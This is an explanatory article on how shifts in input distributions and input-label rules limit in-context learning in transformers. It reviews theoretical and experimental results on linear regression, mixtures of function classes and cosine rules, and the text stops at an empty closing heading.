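# How distribution shift in inputs and input-label mappings limits in-context learning

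## What is in-context learning, and what can shift?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Most research on it concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, which take in a sequence and predict its continuation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, together with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Before then, language models usually learned a new task through fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 instead typically received between 10 and 100 examples in its prompt.

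A prompt for sentiment classification might look like this:

```
A warm and funny film → positive
Two hours I will never get back → negative
The cast is superb →
```

Each pair of an input and its label is an in-context example, the last input is the query, and the function that turns inputs into labels is the rule, or input-label mapping. The same format works with numbers:

```
(1, 0) → 2
(0, 1) → 3
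(2, 1) →
```

If the rule is "twice the first number plus three times the second", the answer is 7. But a rule that also adds the product of the two numbers fits both examples too, and it gives 9. The prompt doesn't determine which rule is correct, so a model that answers 7 does so because its training favoured simpler rules. Much of the research on distribution shift examines how far in-context learning depends on training in this way.

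The sentiment prompt is harder to interpret than the numerical one. GPT-3's training text surely contained film reviews and the word "positive", so a correct answer may depend little on the two examples above the query. Without knowing everything in the training text, an outsider can't tell how new a task is to the model.

### A setting with known training data

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around this problem by generating all of the training data themselves. They chose a function class, a family of rules of the same form, and built each training sequence from a newly drawn member. For linear functions, they drew 20 new coefficients, w, for each sequence from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They then drew a series of inputs x, each also a list of 20 Gaussian numbers, and computed each label as y = w·x, which multiplies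 each coefficient by the matching entry of x and adds the results. The transformer received the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict each label from the pairs before it. Training adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared error of those predictions.

The model was small, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Garg and colleagues trained it from scratch on only such sequences, with no text. They used 500,000 training steps of 64 sequences each, which covered 32 million different rules. To test the model, they fixed its weights, drew a new w, and measured the error on a query after a given number of in-context examples.

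Under their definition, a model in-context learns a function class if its average error on the query falls below a chosen threshold. The average runs over a stated distribution of rules and a stated distribution of inputs, so a model can meet the definition for one pair of distributions and fail to meet it for another.

The baseline in this setting is least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function. It chooses the coefficients w that minimize the sum of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² over the examples, then applies them to the query. When the labels contain no noise and the prompt has at least as many examples as coefficients (here 20), least squares recovers the rule exactly. With fewer examples, many choices of w fit perfectly, and the method picks the smallest. When the labels are noisy, a variant called ridge regression does better because it penalizes large coefficients, which makes the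 fit follow the noise less closely.

On new rules from the training distribution, the transformer came close to matching least squares. Garg and colleagues measured an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with 0 for least squares and 1 for always answering 0. They also checked whether the model could have stored the rules from training and looked up the nearest match. Even the best match among 32 million stored rules would leave an error of about 0.2. A second model, trained on only 10,000 distinct rules, reached a similarly low error, although the best match in its training data would have left an error of around 0.5. Memory of individual rules can't account for these results, so the model must compute something from the examples.

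### Input shift, mapping shift and query shift

Let P_train and P_test be the training and test distributions, x an input, and f a rule. A prompt can differ from training in the following ways.

| Shift | In symbols | Example, after training on y = w·x |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) | The prompt's inputs are three times as large as those in training |
| Mapping shift | P_train(f) ≠ P_test(f) | The prompt's labels follow y = (w·x)² |
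| Query shift | P_test(x_query) ≠ P_test(xᵢ) | The in-context examples have only positive entries, the query only negative ones |

Papers use different names for these shifts. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) calls input shift "covariate shift" and mapping shift "task shift". Input shift is a difference between a prompt's inputs and the training inputs, whereas query shift is a difference between the query and the examples in the same prompt. The distinction matters in practice. Garg and colleagues' model did well when the query came from a different region than the examples, but much less well when the inputs were three times their usual scale.

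An ordinary classifier learns one relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), and mapping shift occurs when that relation later changes, as when a bank revises its criteria for a good loan. For in-context learning, every training sequence has its own rule, so P(Y|X) differs between prompts by design, and it is normal for a prompt to have coefficients that never occurred in training. Mapping shift is therefore a change in the distribution over rules.

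That distribution can shift within the function class used in training or to a different class. In the first case, the prompt's coefficients may come from an unusual region of the class. When Garg and colleagues tripled the coefficients, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to about 0.028, which is still small. In the second case, the labels may come from functions such as quadratics or sine waves, which no choice of w can reproduce. Both cases are called a "new task" or "unseen function", but success with new coefficients is evidence only that the model can fit a linear rule, which it was trained to do. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested rules from outside the trained classes and found limited evidence that models generalise to them.

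The word "tolerate" is similarly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer tolerates task shifts, meaning that its error approaches that of the best linear predictor for the prompt when training and test prompts are long enough. But if the rule is y = x² and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the best predictor of the form w·x outputs 0 for every query, because positive and negative inputs cancel out, so a model can tolerate this shift in the technical sense and still miss the rule completely.

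### When the right answer to a prompt changes

The terms above describe which ingredient of a prompt has changed, but not whether a model that had learned its training task perfectly would still be right. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, address that question by treating the whole prompt, examples and query together, as a single input p. They use "covariate shift over prompts" to mean that the distribution of prompts changes but P(y | p), the distribution of the query's label given the prompt, does not.

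Their example of a shift that meets the definition is a model whose training inputs are mostly positive and whose test inputs are negative, with labels generated in the same way throughout. For linear rules with standard Gaussian coefficients and noise of variance σ², the best prediction is

x_query · (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X stacks the inputs of the in-context examples, y stacks their labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, and it becomes least squares as σ² goes to zero. The formula contains the inputs that appear in the prompt but not the distribution they came from. Moving the inputs therefore changes which prompts occur and leaves the right answer to each of them alone.

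Added label noise does not meet the definition because it can change the right prediction for the same prompt. Suppose that training used noiseless labels and the test prompts contain noise. In a case with a single coefficient, the prompt contains one example, an input of 1 with label 2, and a query input of 3. Without noise, the coefficient must be 2, so the answer is 6. With noise of variance 1, the formula gives a coefficient of 2/(1 + 1) = 1, so the best answer is 3.

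This distinction affects what we can conclude from a failure. A model that answers 6 in the noisy case has done what it was trained to do. Likewise, in their own test with noisy labels, Garg and colleagues don't expect a model trained on noiseless data to have learned the regularised method. An error under shifted inputs is stronger evidence against the model, because the ideal solution to the training task would have handled those prompts correctly.

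A shift in the input-label mapping can change the right prediction for a given prompt, but it doesn't always. If a noiseless prompt contains enough examples to determine the coefficients w, the right prediction is w·x whatever distribution w came from, so unusual coefficients amount to a covariate shift over prompts. If it contains fewer, the right prediction depends in part on which coefficients are common, and it changes when their distribution does. A new function class is a more radical shift. No linear rule can fit a long prompt with quadratic labels, so training on noiseless linear rules does not determine a right prediction for it.

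### What training leaves undetermined

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz make this precise in their Lemma 1. Under squared loss, the model with the lowest possible expected error outputs E[y | prompt], the average value of the query's label given the prompt, for almost every prompt that the training distribution covers. The proof splits the expected error of any model M into two parts:

E[(M(p) − y)²] = E[(M(p) − E[y | p])²] + E[Var(y | p)]

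The last term is the variation in labels that remains once the prompt is known, and no model can reduce it. The term before it is never negative and is zero only if M(p) equals E[y | p] on all prompts except a set of probability zero.

In the linear setting, E[y | p] is the least squares or ridge prediction, so any sufficiently flexible model with enough training should come close to it on prompts like those in training. A transformer's match with least squares on those prompts is therefore weak evidence that the transformer has learned least squares as a general procedure.

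The formula also implies that the training error does not depend on what the model outputs for prompts with zero probability in training, because both expectations run over training prompts alone. If every training input is positive, for example, a model that applies least squares to all prompts has the same training error as one that applies it only to prompts with positive inputs and answers 0 to the rest. No amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz conclude that performance on prompts that training does not cover is not guaranteed and depends on inductive biases, which are preferences that come from the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the loss function.

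In this setting, some inputs are too improbable to appear in any feasible training run. For example, the chance that all ten entries of a standard Gaussian input exceed 4 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵. Formally, input shift never leaves the region where the lemma applies, because a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to inputs of every size, but this offers little assurance in practice. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) makes the general argument for models that predict sequences: two models can be almost indistinguishable in their fit to the training distribution, even with infinite data, and still behave radically differently on very improbable prompts. In its example, one model learns in context and the other does not. For the same reason, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz argue that only shifts towards prompts that were very improbable in training can expose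 such differences. In their experiments, in-context learning broke down when the shift was severe.

Shift is clearer with new function classes, because a prompt drawn from one can be impossible under the training distribution. According to *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), when the function behind the data has no support in the training distribution, a model's predictions tend to converge to incorrect solutions. Extra examples may then stabilize the predictions without making them correct. The paper leaves open how to define support in practice, because training never samples most of the data within it.

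Ahuja and Lopez-Paz note that an equivalent of Lemma 1 holds for cross-entropy, the loss generally used to train language models, so the logic does not depend on numerical labels. In the synthetic setting, the experimenter knows exactly which prompts training covers, but nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for text from the web. The lemma gives a reason to expect that training data leaves a language model's behaviour on some prompts undetermined, but no way to identify those prompts.

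Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning acquires new rules or selects among those the model already has. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call these possibilities "skill learning" and "skill recognition". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe in-context learning as inferring a concept that the examples share. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) likewise treats it as more a matter of identifying a task than learning one. Brown and colleagues suspected that the answer varies by task, since translation must be learned in training but the use of invented words might be learned from the prompt.

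## What goes wrong when the inputs shift but the rule stays the same?

When the inputs shift but the rule does not, the right answer to each prompt stays the same, so any additional error comes from the model. Transformers trained on linear rules make such errors. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues traced them to a specific cause in a transformer simple enough to solve exactly. Their formula predicts behaviour that can be compared with that of larger models.

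### What linear self-attention learns

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in its input. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then adds up the contents of the positions in proportion to their scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues removed the softmax and all but one layer, leaving a single layer of linear self-attention.

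The model receives the prompt as a table with one column per in-context example, which holds the d entries of the input xᵢ with the label yᵢ underneath. A final column holds the query, with a 0 in place of its label. Each training prompt has N examples of a new linear rule y = w·x. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, which gives the variance of each entry and how the entries vary together.

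After training, the only weights that affect the prediction amount to one matrix, A. It gives each example the score xᵢᵀA x_query, and the prediction is the average of the labels after multiplying each by its example's score. For a test prompt with M examples:

ŷ = x_queryᵀ A · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The case of a single coefficient shows where A comes from. Each label is w·xᵢ, so the average of yᵢxᵢ is w·s, where s is the average of xᵢ² in the prompt. The prediction is therefore A·s·w·x_query, which is right when A = 1/s. But s varies from prompt to prompt, while A is a weight and has the same value for all of them. The value that minimises the expected squared error is E[s]/E[s²]. If the inputs have variance λ, then E[s] = λ and E[s²] = λ²(1 + 2/N), so

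A = 1 / (λ(1 + 2/N))

With long training prompts, A is close to 1/λ, the inverse of the input variance in training. The general result has the same form. A equals Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I

and tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. As N grows, Γ approaches Λ. For finite N, the model's answers are somewhat too small, however many examples the test prompt has. With 20 entries of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, for instance, Γ is 1.525 times the identity matrix, and the predictions level off at about 66% of the true values.

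Zhang and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution, although the loss is not convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a worse one. With infinitesimally small steps, unlimited prompts and suitable starting weights, gradient descent converges to the lowest loss this architecture can achieve, so more training of the same kind would not help.

Least squares uses the same average of yᵢxᵢ but multiplies it by a different matrix:

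ŷ = x_queryᵀ ((1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The matrix in the inner brackets is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. Least squares computes its correction for input scale from the prompt's examples, while linear self-attention applies a correction fixed in its weights during training. When the prompt's inputs resemble the training inputs, the two corrections are nearly the same, and so are the predictions.

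### What happens when the inputs double

Suppose the model was trained on long prompts whose inputs are single numbers with variance 1. In the test prompt, the true slope is 3 and the inputs are twice their usual size, say 2 and −2, with labels 6 and −6. The average of yᵢxᵢ is then 12. The model divides this by the training variance, 1, and predicts as if the slope were 12. For a query of 2, it predicts 24 instead of 6. Least squares divides 12 by the average of xᵢ² in the prompt, which is 4, and recovers the slope of 3.

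In general, multiplying the inputs by c also multiplies the labels by c, so every product yᵢxᵢ is multiplied by c². The fixed correction does not offset this, so the prediction is c² times the correct value. For example, if the inputs are a third of their usual size, the prediction is a ninth of the correct value. More examples do not help, because they only make the average of yᵢxᵢ more precise.

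### Why the same model tolerates other shifts

Query shift does much less harm in long prompts. If the in-context examples still come from the training distribution, their covariance approaches Λ as the prompt gets longer. The covariance then cancels Γ⁻¹, and the prediction approaches x_queryᵀw for any query. This holds even if the query is ten times its usual size or comes from a region with no examples, because the formula uses only the examples to estimate the rule.

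This cancellation is incomplete in short prompts. Suppose Λ is the identity and the query is orthogonal to every example. The formula then gives 0, which is reasonable because the examples don't vary in the query's direction and so contain no information about the coefficients in that direction.

The model tolerates task shift only in the sense that its error approaches that of the best linear predictor. Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires the inputs to keep their training covariance, and it splits the remaining gap into two terms, one that shrinks as 1/M and one that shrinks as 1/N². If y = x³ and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches 3, so the model predicts 3x. It predicts 3 at x = 1, where the true label is 1, and 9 at x = 3, where the true label is 27.

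The guarantee is more useful for new coefficients within the linear class. The formula is proportional to the labels, so if all the coefficients triple, the prediction triples too. Other trained models don't always scale this way. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained models on coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients from wider ranges while keeping the input distribution the same. For models with linear attention, the squared error on linear rules rose from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 29.71 across the test ranges. Softmax attention and several of its variants also degraded sharply. A single layer of linear attention trained as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem cannot fail in this way, so the failure probably comes from something their model leaves out, and their result on task shift can't be assumed to hold for transformers in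 general.

### Training on inputs of varying scale

Zhang and colleagues studied in theory whether varying the input distribution during training would fix this problem. They drew a new diagonal covariance matrix for each training prompt, so that no single correction was right for every prompt. Linear self-attention still converges to the best solution available to it, which is again one fixed matrix.

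With a single coefficient and long prompts, the prediction is A·λ·w·x_query, where λ is now the variance of the inputs in that prompt. Prompts with a large λ also have larger queries and larger errors, so they count for more in the loss. The expected loss is lowest when A = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. Zhang and colleagues work out the case in which λ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so E[λ²] = 2, E[λ³] = 6 and A = 1/3. The prediction is then λ/3 times the right answer, or one third of it on average.

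The model is right only for prompts whose variance is 3. At a variance of 1 it gives a third of the right answer, and at 6 it gives double. Its squared error averaged over the training distribution is a third of what it would be if the model always answered 0, so the failure doesn't depend on a shift between training and test. A single linear layer can't divide by a quantity that depends on the prompt, and training on varied data doesn't change that.

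### Do more layers or a softmax help?

Real transformers have many layers. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) examines what the additional layers change, using linear attention with L layers that share the same weights. Each layer in effect takes one step of gradient descent on the in-context examples, adjusting an estimate of the rule to reduce the remaining error. The weights set the step size. If all training prompts are long and have the same input covariance, one well-sized step already solves the task, so more layers don't help. The trained model is then specialised to that covariance however many layers it has.

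Bordelon and colleagues give a formula for the loss under a new covariance. When the inputs are scaled by c, it implies that the prediction equals the right answer multiplied by

1 − (1 − c²)ᴸ

With one layer, this is c², which matches Zhang and colleagues' result. When inputs are twice their usual size, two layers give −8 times the right answer and three layers give 28 times. Each step overshoots because its size was tuned for smaller inputs, and the next step overshoots further in the opposite direction. When inputs are half their usual size, the steps are too short, so additional layers help. The prediction rises from 25% of the right answer with one layer to 44% with two and 58% with three. Additional layers stop helping once c² reaches 2, when inputs are about 1.4 times as large as in training. Bordelon and colleagues also rotated the covariance matrix without rescaling it, and the loss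 grew with the angle at every depth they tested. In their model, depth became useful for long prompts once the training covariances varied between prompts.

The missing softmax is another simplification. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that softmax attention gives nearly the same output as linear attention when the inputs are centred on zero, as they are in the standard linear task. Softmax models could therefore plausibly have a counterpart to the c² problem. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) supports this with its finding that a simplified transformer is no longer optimal once the covariance of the inputs changes, though it is robust to a change in their mean.

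In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a single softmax layer in a setting where the failure takes a different form. Every input is one of K unit vectors at right angles to one another, and the rule is linear. In a long prompt, the query also appears among the labeled examples, so the model only has to find a matching example and copy its label. Training produces scores that are high for matching examples and low for all others.

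Deng and colleagues then replaced the list of vectors with a new one. The rule and the copying strategy remain valid, but the scores depend on how the new vectors overlap with the old ones. If the new vectors are all at right angles to the old ones, every example receives the same score, and the model outputs the average of the labels in the prompt. Their formula then gives an error of (K − 1)/K times that of always answering 0, which they describe as no better than random guessing. Scores can also be equal when both lists span the same space, for example if the query is a new vector that points in the average direction of all the old ones. Small rotations of the list increase the error only slightly.

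This setting is somewhat closer to language than Gaussian numbers are, since text also consists of items from a fixed list. However, a language model uses the same vocabulary in training and afterwards, so a prompt is unlikely to consist entirely of directions that never appeared in training. A weaker effect might carry over, in which a matching step that works well on common inputs works less well on rare ones. We can't tell from the theory alone whether this happens in language models, or how often.

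### How full transformers respond

The experiments with full transformers date from 2022 and 2023 and used small networks modelled on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They are old, but still a useful check on the formulas above. Garg and colleagues ran the most varied tests, using a model for rules with 20 coefficients. The table gives the model's error after 40 in-context examples. Least squares has an error of 0 in every case.

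| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| The query equals one of the examples | 0.0005 |
| The examples share one pattern of signs, the query usually has another | 0.004 |
| Inputs at half their usual size | 0.013 |
| Inputs at twice their usual size | 0.043 |
| Inputs at a third of their usual size | 0.30 |
| Inputs at three times their usual size | 0.58 |

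The model's error also rose little when only the query doubled in size or shrank by a factor of up to 16. When the query was orthogonal to all the examples, the model's output was close to 0, like that of the linear formula.

Zhang and colleagues identify the scaling results as the same failure they found in linear self-attention, but the transformer's errors are much smaller. At three times the usual scale, the linear self-attention formula gives a prediction nine times too large. It misses by eight times the true label, so its squared error is at least 64 times that of answering 0, while the transformer's error is 0.58. The subspace test separates the two models even more clearly. Garg and colleagues rescaled these inputs to their usual average squared length, so the variance in each of the ten remaining directions was 2 instead of 1. A fixed correction would double every prediction, but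 the transformer's error was 0.0014 after only 20 examples. It must therefore compute at least part of the correction from the prompt, and this computation seems to work over a limited range of scales around those in training.

Garg and colleagues applied the same rescaling in every test except those on scale, to keep the effect of scale separate from the effect being tested. The model's good results therefore apply only to inputs with an unfamiliar arrangement but a familiar overall size.

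Keeping the overall size of the inputs fixed did not always preserve the model's accuracy. In one test, the variances in the 20 directions fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, then were rescaled so that the largest was about 12.5 and the smallest about 0.03. The model matched least squares up to 10 examples. After that, its error stopped falling, although in most cases it stayed below half that of a nearest-neighbour method.

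Tripling either the inputs or the coefficients triples the labels, but tripling the coefficients left an error of only 0.028, so large labels alone can't explain the error of 0.58 with tripled inputs. In numerical tasks, dividing the tripled inputs by 3 and leaving the labels unchanged should reduce the error about twentyfold, because it produces the same prompt as tripling the coefficients. Across models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, larger models had lower error under most shifts, but there was no clear trend when the inputs changed scale. Models that differed only in their random seed also varied widely on that test.

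Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiments with the GPT-2 architecture, again with 20 entries per input. They trained some models with a fixed identity covariance and others with random diagonal covariances, whose variances they drew from an exponential distribution, as in their theorem. At test time, they drew random covariances the same way and multiplied them by 1, 4 or 9. Multiplying the variance by 9 makes the inputs three times as large.

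The models trained on a fixed covariance succeeded at a factor of 1, where the variances already differed from those in training, but failed at 4 and 9. The models trained on varied covariances did better on the high-variance prompts, though they still fell short of least squares at 9. With the same varied training, the formula for linear self-attention gives errors of about 0.33, 6.3 and 43 times the error of answering 0 at factors of 1, 4 and 9. So the nonlinear models gained from varied data in a way the linear layer can't. But the test at 9 also went well beyond that data, since the average variance at test time was 9, and a variance drawn in training exceeds 9 only about once in 8,000 draws.

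### Moving the inputs away from zero

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the mean of the inputs instead of their scale. Each training input had 10 entries drawn from a standard Gaussian. At test time, they raised the mean of every entry from 0 to 2, which they call a mild shift, or to 4, which they call a severe one.

Even the mild shift makes inputs much longer than those in the training data. A typical training input has a length of √10, or about 3. The typical length is √50, or about 7, under the mild shift and √170, or about 13, under the severe shift. A training input reaches a length of √50 about once in four million draws, and the probability of reaching √170 is roughly 3 × 10⁻³¹. Nearly all inputs in the test prompts are unusually long by comparison with the training data, and they all point in roughly the same direction.

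They compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with five set-based networks of 4 to 26 layers. A set-based network processes each in-context example separately, averages the results and combines the average with the query. Its answer therefore can't depend on the order of the examples, which suits the task because the order doesn't affect least squares either. Even so, the transformers came closer to least squares on prompts from the training distribution. Under the mild shift, their performance declined gradually, while the set-based networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither architecture showed any in-context learning. The pattern was the same with noiseless labels and with label noise of variance 1.

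These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Optimal Attention Temperature* that a change in the mean is harmless. That finding concerns a simplified transformer with ideal parameters, while Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested a full trained network on inputs very far from the training data. The linear formula of Zhang and colleagues also suggests that changing the mean would cause errors, because it depends on the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, which changes with the mean as well as the variance. If all ten entries have a mean of 2, the average squared component of the inputs along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) rises from 1 to 41, and the formula overstates that part of the rule by a factor of 41. With a mean of 4, the factor is 161.

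Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that a network's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones. This held for both architectures, and it is a problem because people usually choose between trained models by comparing their errors on held-out data from the training distribution. The evidence comes from seven networks and one type of shift, so it can't establish how often the two rankings disagree. Still, someone who expects shifted inputs should test the candidates on them.

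## What did Yadlowsky and colleagues find when the rule was new?

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind changed the rule relating inputs to labels but drew the in-context inputs from the same standard Gaussian distribution in training and in every test. The study therefore provides evidence about mapping shift but not input shift, although later papers cite it when discussing both.

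The researchers wanted to know whether a transformer trained on several function classes could predict well when the prompt's rule belonged to none of them. They first checked whether it could handle the classes it had seen when only the prompt's examples indicated which class was in use.

### The model and its training data

The transformer had the same design as Garg and colleagues' model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, but it was trained on 32 times as many sequences. Training ran for one million steps of 1,024 sequences each, or about 1.02 billion sequences. The rules came from four function classes.

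| Function class | Rule | What differs between sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear | y = β·x / √20 | All 20 coefficients in β |
| Sparse linear | y = β·x / √s | Which s coefficients are non-zero (usually s = 2), and their values |
| Two-layer ReLU network | y = β·σ(Wx) / √(20 × 100) | The weights W and β of a random network with 100 hidden units |
| Sinusoid | y = β cos(2πωx) | The height β and the frequency ω |

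Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Dividing by the square roots keeps the labels at a similar size across classes. Inputs had 20 entries, except in the sinusoid experiments, where each input was a single number. The published results use noiseless labels, but the researchers found similar results when they added noise.

Most of the models were trained on a mixture of two classes of rules. Each training sequence uses a rule drawn from the first class with probability w and from the second with probability 1 − w. With dense and sparse functions and w = 0.25, about a quarter of the sequences have a dense rule and the rest a sparse one. Setting w to 1 or 0 produces a specialist, a model trained on one class alone.

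### Choosing between the trained classes

Dense and sparse linear functions make a good test because the best way to predict depends on which class the rule comes from. Suppose the prompt has 16 examples and each input has 20 entries. If the rule is dense, the examples determine it in only 16 of 20 directions, so even the best method has an average squared error of about 4/20 = 0.2, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

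If only two coefficients are non-zero, a method that uses this fact can do much better than least squares. They can occupy any of 190 pairs of positions. Any pair can fit two examples exactly, but with noiseless labels only the correct pair also fits a third. In principle, 16 examples are more than enough to recover a sparse rule exactly, whereas least squares would still have an error of about 0.2.

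Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on equal shares of dense and sparse functions and tested it with 16 examples. On each class, it predicted about as well as a model trained only on that class. Garg and colleagues had already shown that such single-class models perform about as well as the best standard methods for each class, so Yadlowsky and colleagues infer that the mixed model is also close to optimal.

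The result held for prompts of different lengths and for other values of w, as long as the relevant class made up a substantial share of the training data. The mixed models' errors were at most slightly higher than the specialist's, and the gap closed quickly as the prompt grew. The pattern was the same for a mixture of dense linear functions and ReLU networks.

Having a substantial share of the training mixture does seem to matter. In a companion paper, *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky report that selecting a class adds almost no error when the training mixture is balanced. For classes that were rare in training, the error did not fall steadily as the prompt gained examples, and the pattern depended on the task. They also found that instructions naming the class could reduce the error from selecting it.

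Model size affected performance on dense and sparse functions but not on ReLU networks. On dense functions, the model with 0.2 million parameters did relatively poorly, while those with 1.2 million and 9.5 million performed similarly. On sparse functions, the two smaller models did significantly worse than the largest.

### Between sparse and dense

The researchers then varied the number of non-zero coefficients across the whole range, although the mixed model had trained only on rules with 2 or 20. Its error stayed level with the specialists' throughout. With very few or very many non-zero coefficients, its predictions were nearly identical to the matching specialist's. With about 4, they fell between the two specialists' predictions.

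With 16 noiseless examples, a rule with four non-zero coefficients can't be mistaken for one with two. Only the dense class fits, so an ideal solution to the training task would make the prediction that the dense specialist approximates, without blending the classes. The model's blend looks like a modest form of generalisation, since neither specialist would have produced it, but it may just mean that the model switches gradually between classes where an exact method would switch abruptly.

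The sparse and dense specialists each predicted poorly on the other's class of functions, even though both classes are linear. The sparse specialist's failure is more informative about distribution shift because its training gave zero probability to functions with 20 non-zero coefficients, so nothing in the data determined how it should respond to them.

With fewer than 20 examples, some dense rule fits any set of labels, so a short sparse prompt contains no evidence that the type of rule has changed. The dense specialist's high error on these prompts is therefore expected from a model trained correctly on dense rules. With 20 or more noiseless examples, least squares recovers sparse rules too, because they are also linear.

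A model can fail less badly on a new class of functions when that class overlaps with the one it was trained on. The model trained only on ReLU networks did poorly on dense linear functions, but its error fell as more examples were added to the prompt. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that the error fell because ReLU networks can approximate linear functions locally.

### Adding a line and a cosine

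The in-between predictions raised the possibility that a transformer can combine the classes it has learned. To test this, the researchers trained a model on equal shares of straight lines and cosines, which have less in common than two kinds of linear function. They used single numbers as inputs so they could plot the model's predictions. Then they tested it on weighted sums of a line and a cosine.

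A mixture of training prompts is easy to confuse with a sum of functions, since both have weights that add up to 1. Take the line y = 2x and the cosine y = cos(2πx):

| x | Line | Cosine | Half of each, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In a training mixture, each sequence takes all of its labels from either a line or a cosine. The weight w changes how often each kind of sequence occurs but never averages their labels. The last column therefore shows a rule that would not appear in training at any value of w.

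The mixed model predicted lines and cosines well but could not fit their sum. Neither specialist could fit it either, although the linear specialist's predictions came close to the line of best fit. When the researchers varied the weights in the sum, the mixed model made reasonable predictions if one part dominated, because a function from training was then a good approximation. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic and had little basis in the examples.

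This result is the study's most direct evidence about new rules. The only unknowns in the sum are the slope of the line and the height and frequency of the cosine, and the model could estimate all three when the line and the cosine appeared in separate prompts. A person who guessed the form of the rule could fit it with a modest number of examples, but the model did not combine its two abilities to do so.

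However, a training mixture of lines and cosines gives zero probability to the sum of a line and a cosine. By Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's lemma, the model's failure on such sums is therefore evidence about its inductive biases and does not show that it learned the training task badly. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that learning new functions in context may require training data that broadly covers the space of functions.

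### Cosines of rare frequency

The other main test used rules that belonged to a trained class but rarely appeared in training. The training cosines had frequencies drawn from a gamma distribution with shape 6 and scale 1/6, which has a mean of 1 and a long tail towards higher values. The researchers tested a model trained only on cosines and the mixed model on frequencies inside and outside the usual range. Both did well on somewhat rare frequencies but broke down as the frequencies became extremely rare.

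Yadlowsky and colleagues put the probability of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 at less than 10⁻⁷, and they expected "approximately 100 examples" of this kind among a billion. The bound is correct, but the count is too high because it treats the bound as if it were the probability itself. For a gamma distribution with these parameters, the chance of exceeding a frequency f is

e⁻⁶ᶠ · (1 + 6f + (6f)²/2! + (6f)³/3! + (6f)⁴/4! + (6f)⁵/5!)

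At f = 5, this gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Frequencies below 0.01 add only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The expected number of training sequences outside the range is therefore about 23 for the specialist and half that for the mixed model, since only half of its sequences were cosines. Nearly all of them would have had frequencies above 5, and most likely none below 0.01.

The same formula shows how quickly the training data thins out.

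| Frequency above | Share of training cosines | Expected number for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 49 | 21 million |
| 3 | 1 in 3,100 | 330,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 320,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 1 in 44 million | 23 |

The correction doesn't change the researchers' conclusion. If anything, it strengthens the case that these tests went beyond what the model had seen, since a few dozen sequences in a billion can hardly have influenced its weights.

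In one respect, this failure counts more against the model than its failure on sums. The gamma distribution can produce a cosine of any positive frequency, so a model that had solved the training task perfectly would still predict correctly at high frequencies, given enough examples.

However, the experiment can't show that rarity alone caused the failure, because the high-frequency cosines that were rarer in training are also harder to predict. About 95% of the inputs lie between −2 and 2. A cosine of frequency 1 completes 4 cycles over that range and a cosine of frequency 5 completes 20, so a small error in the estimated frequency matters more relative to the length of a cycle. Nearby examples are also a poorer guide to the query. Training another model mostly on high frequencies would help separate the two explanations. If it predicted high frequencies well and low frequencies poorly,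 rarity would be the better explanation.

### How far does the evidence reach?

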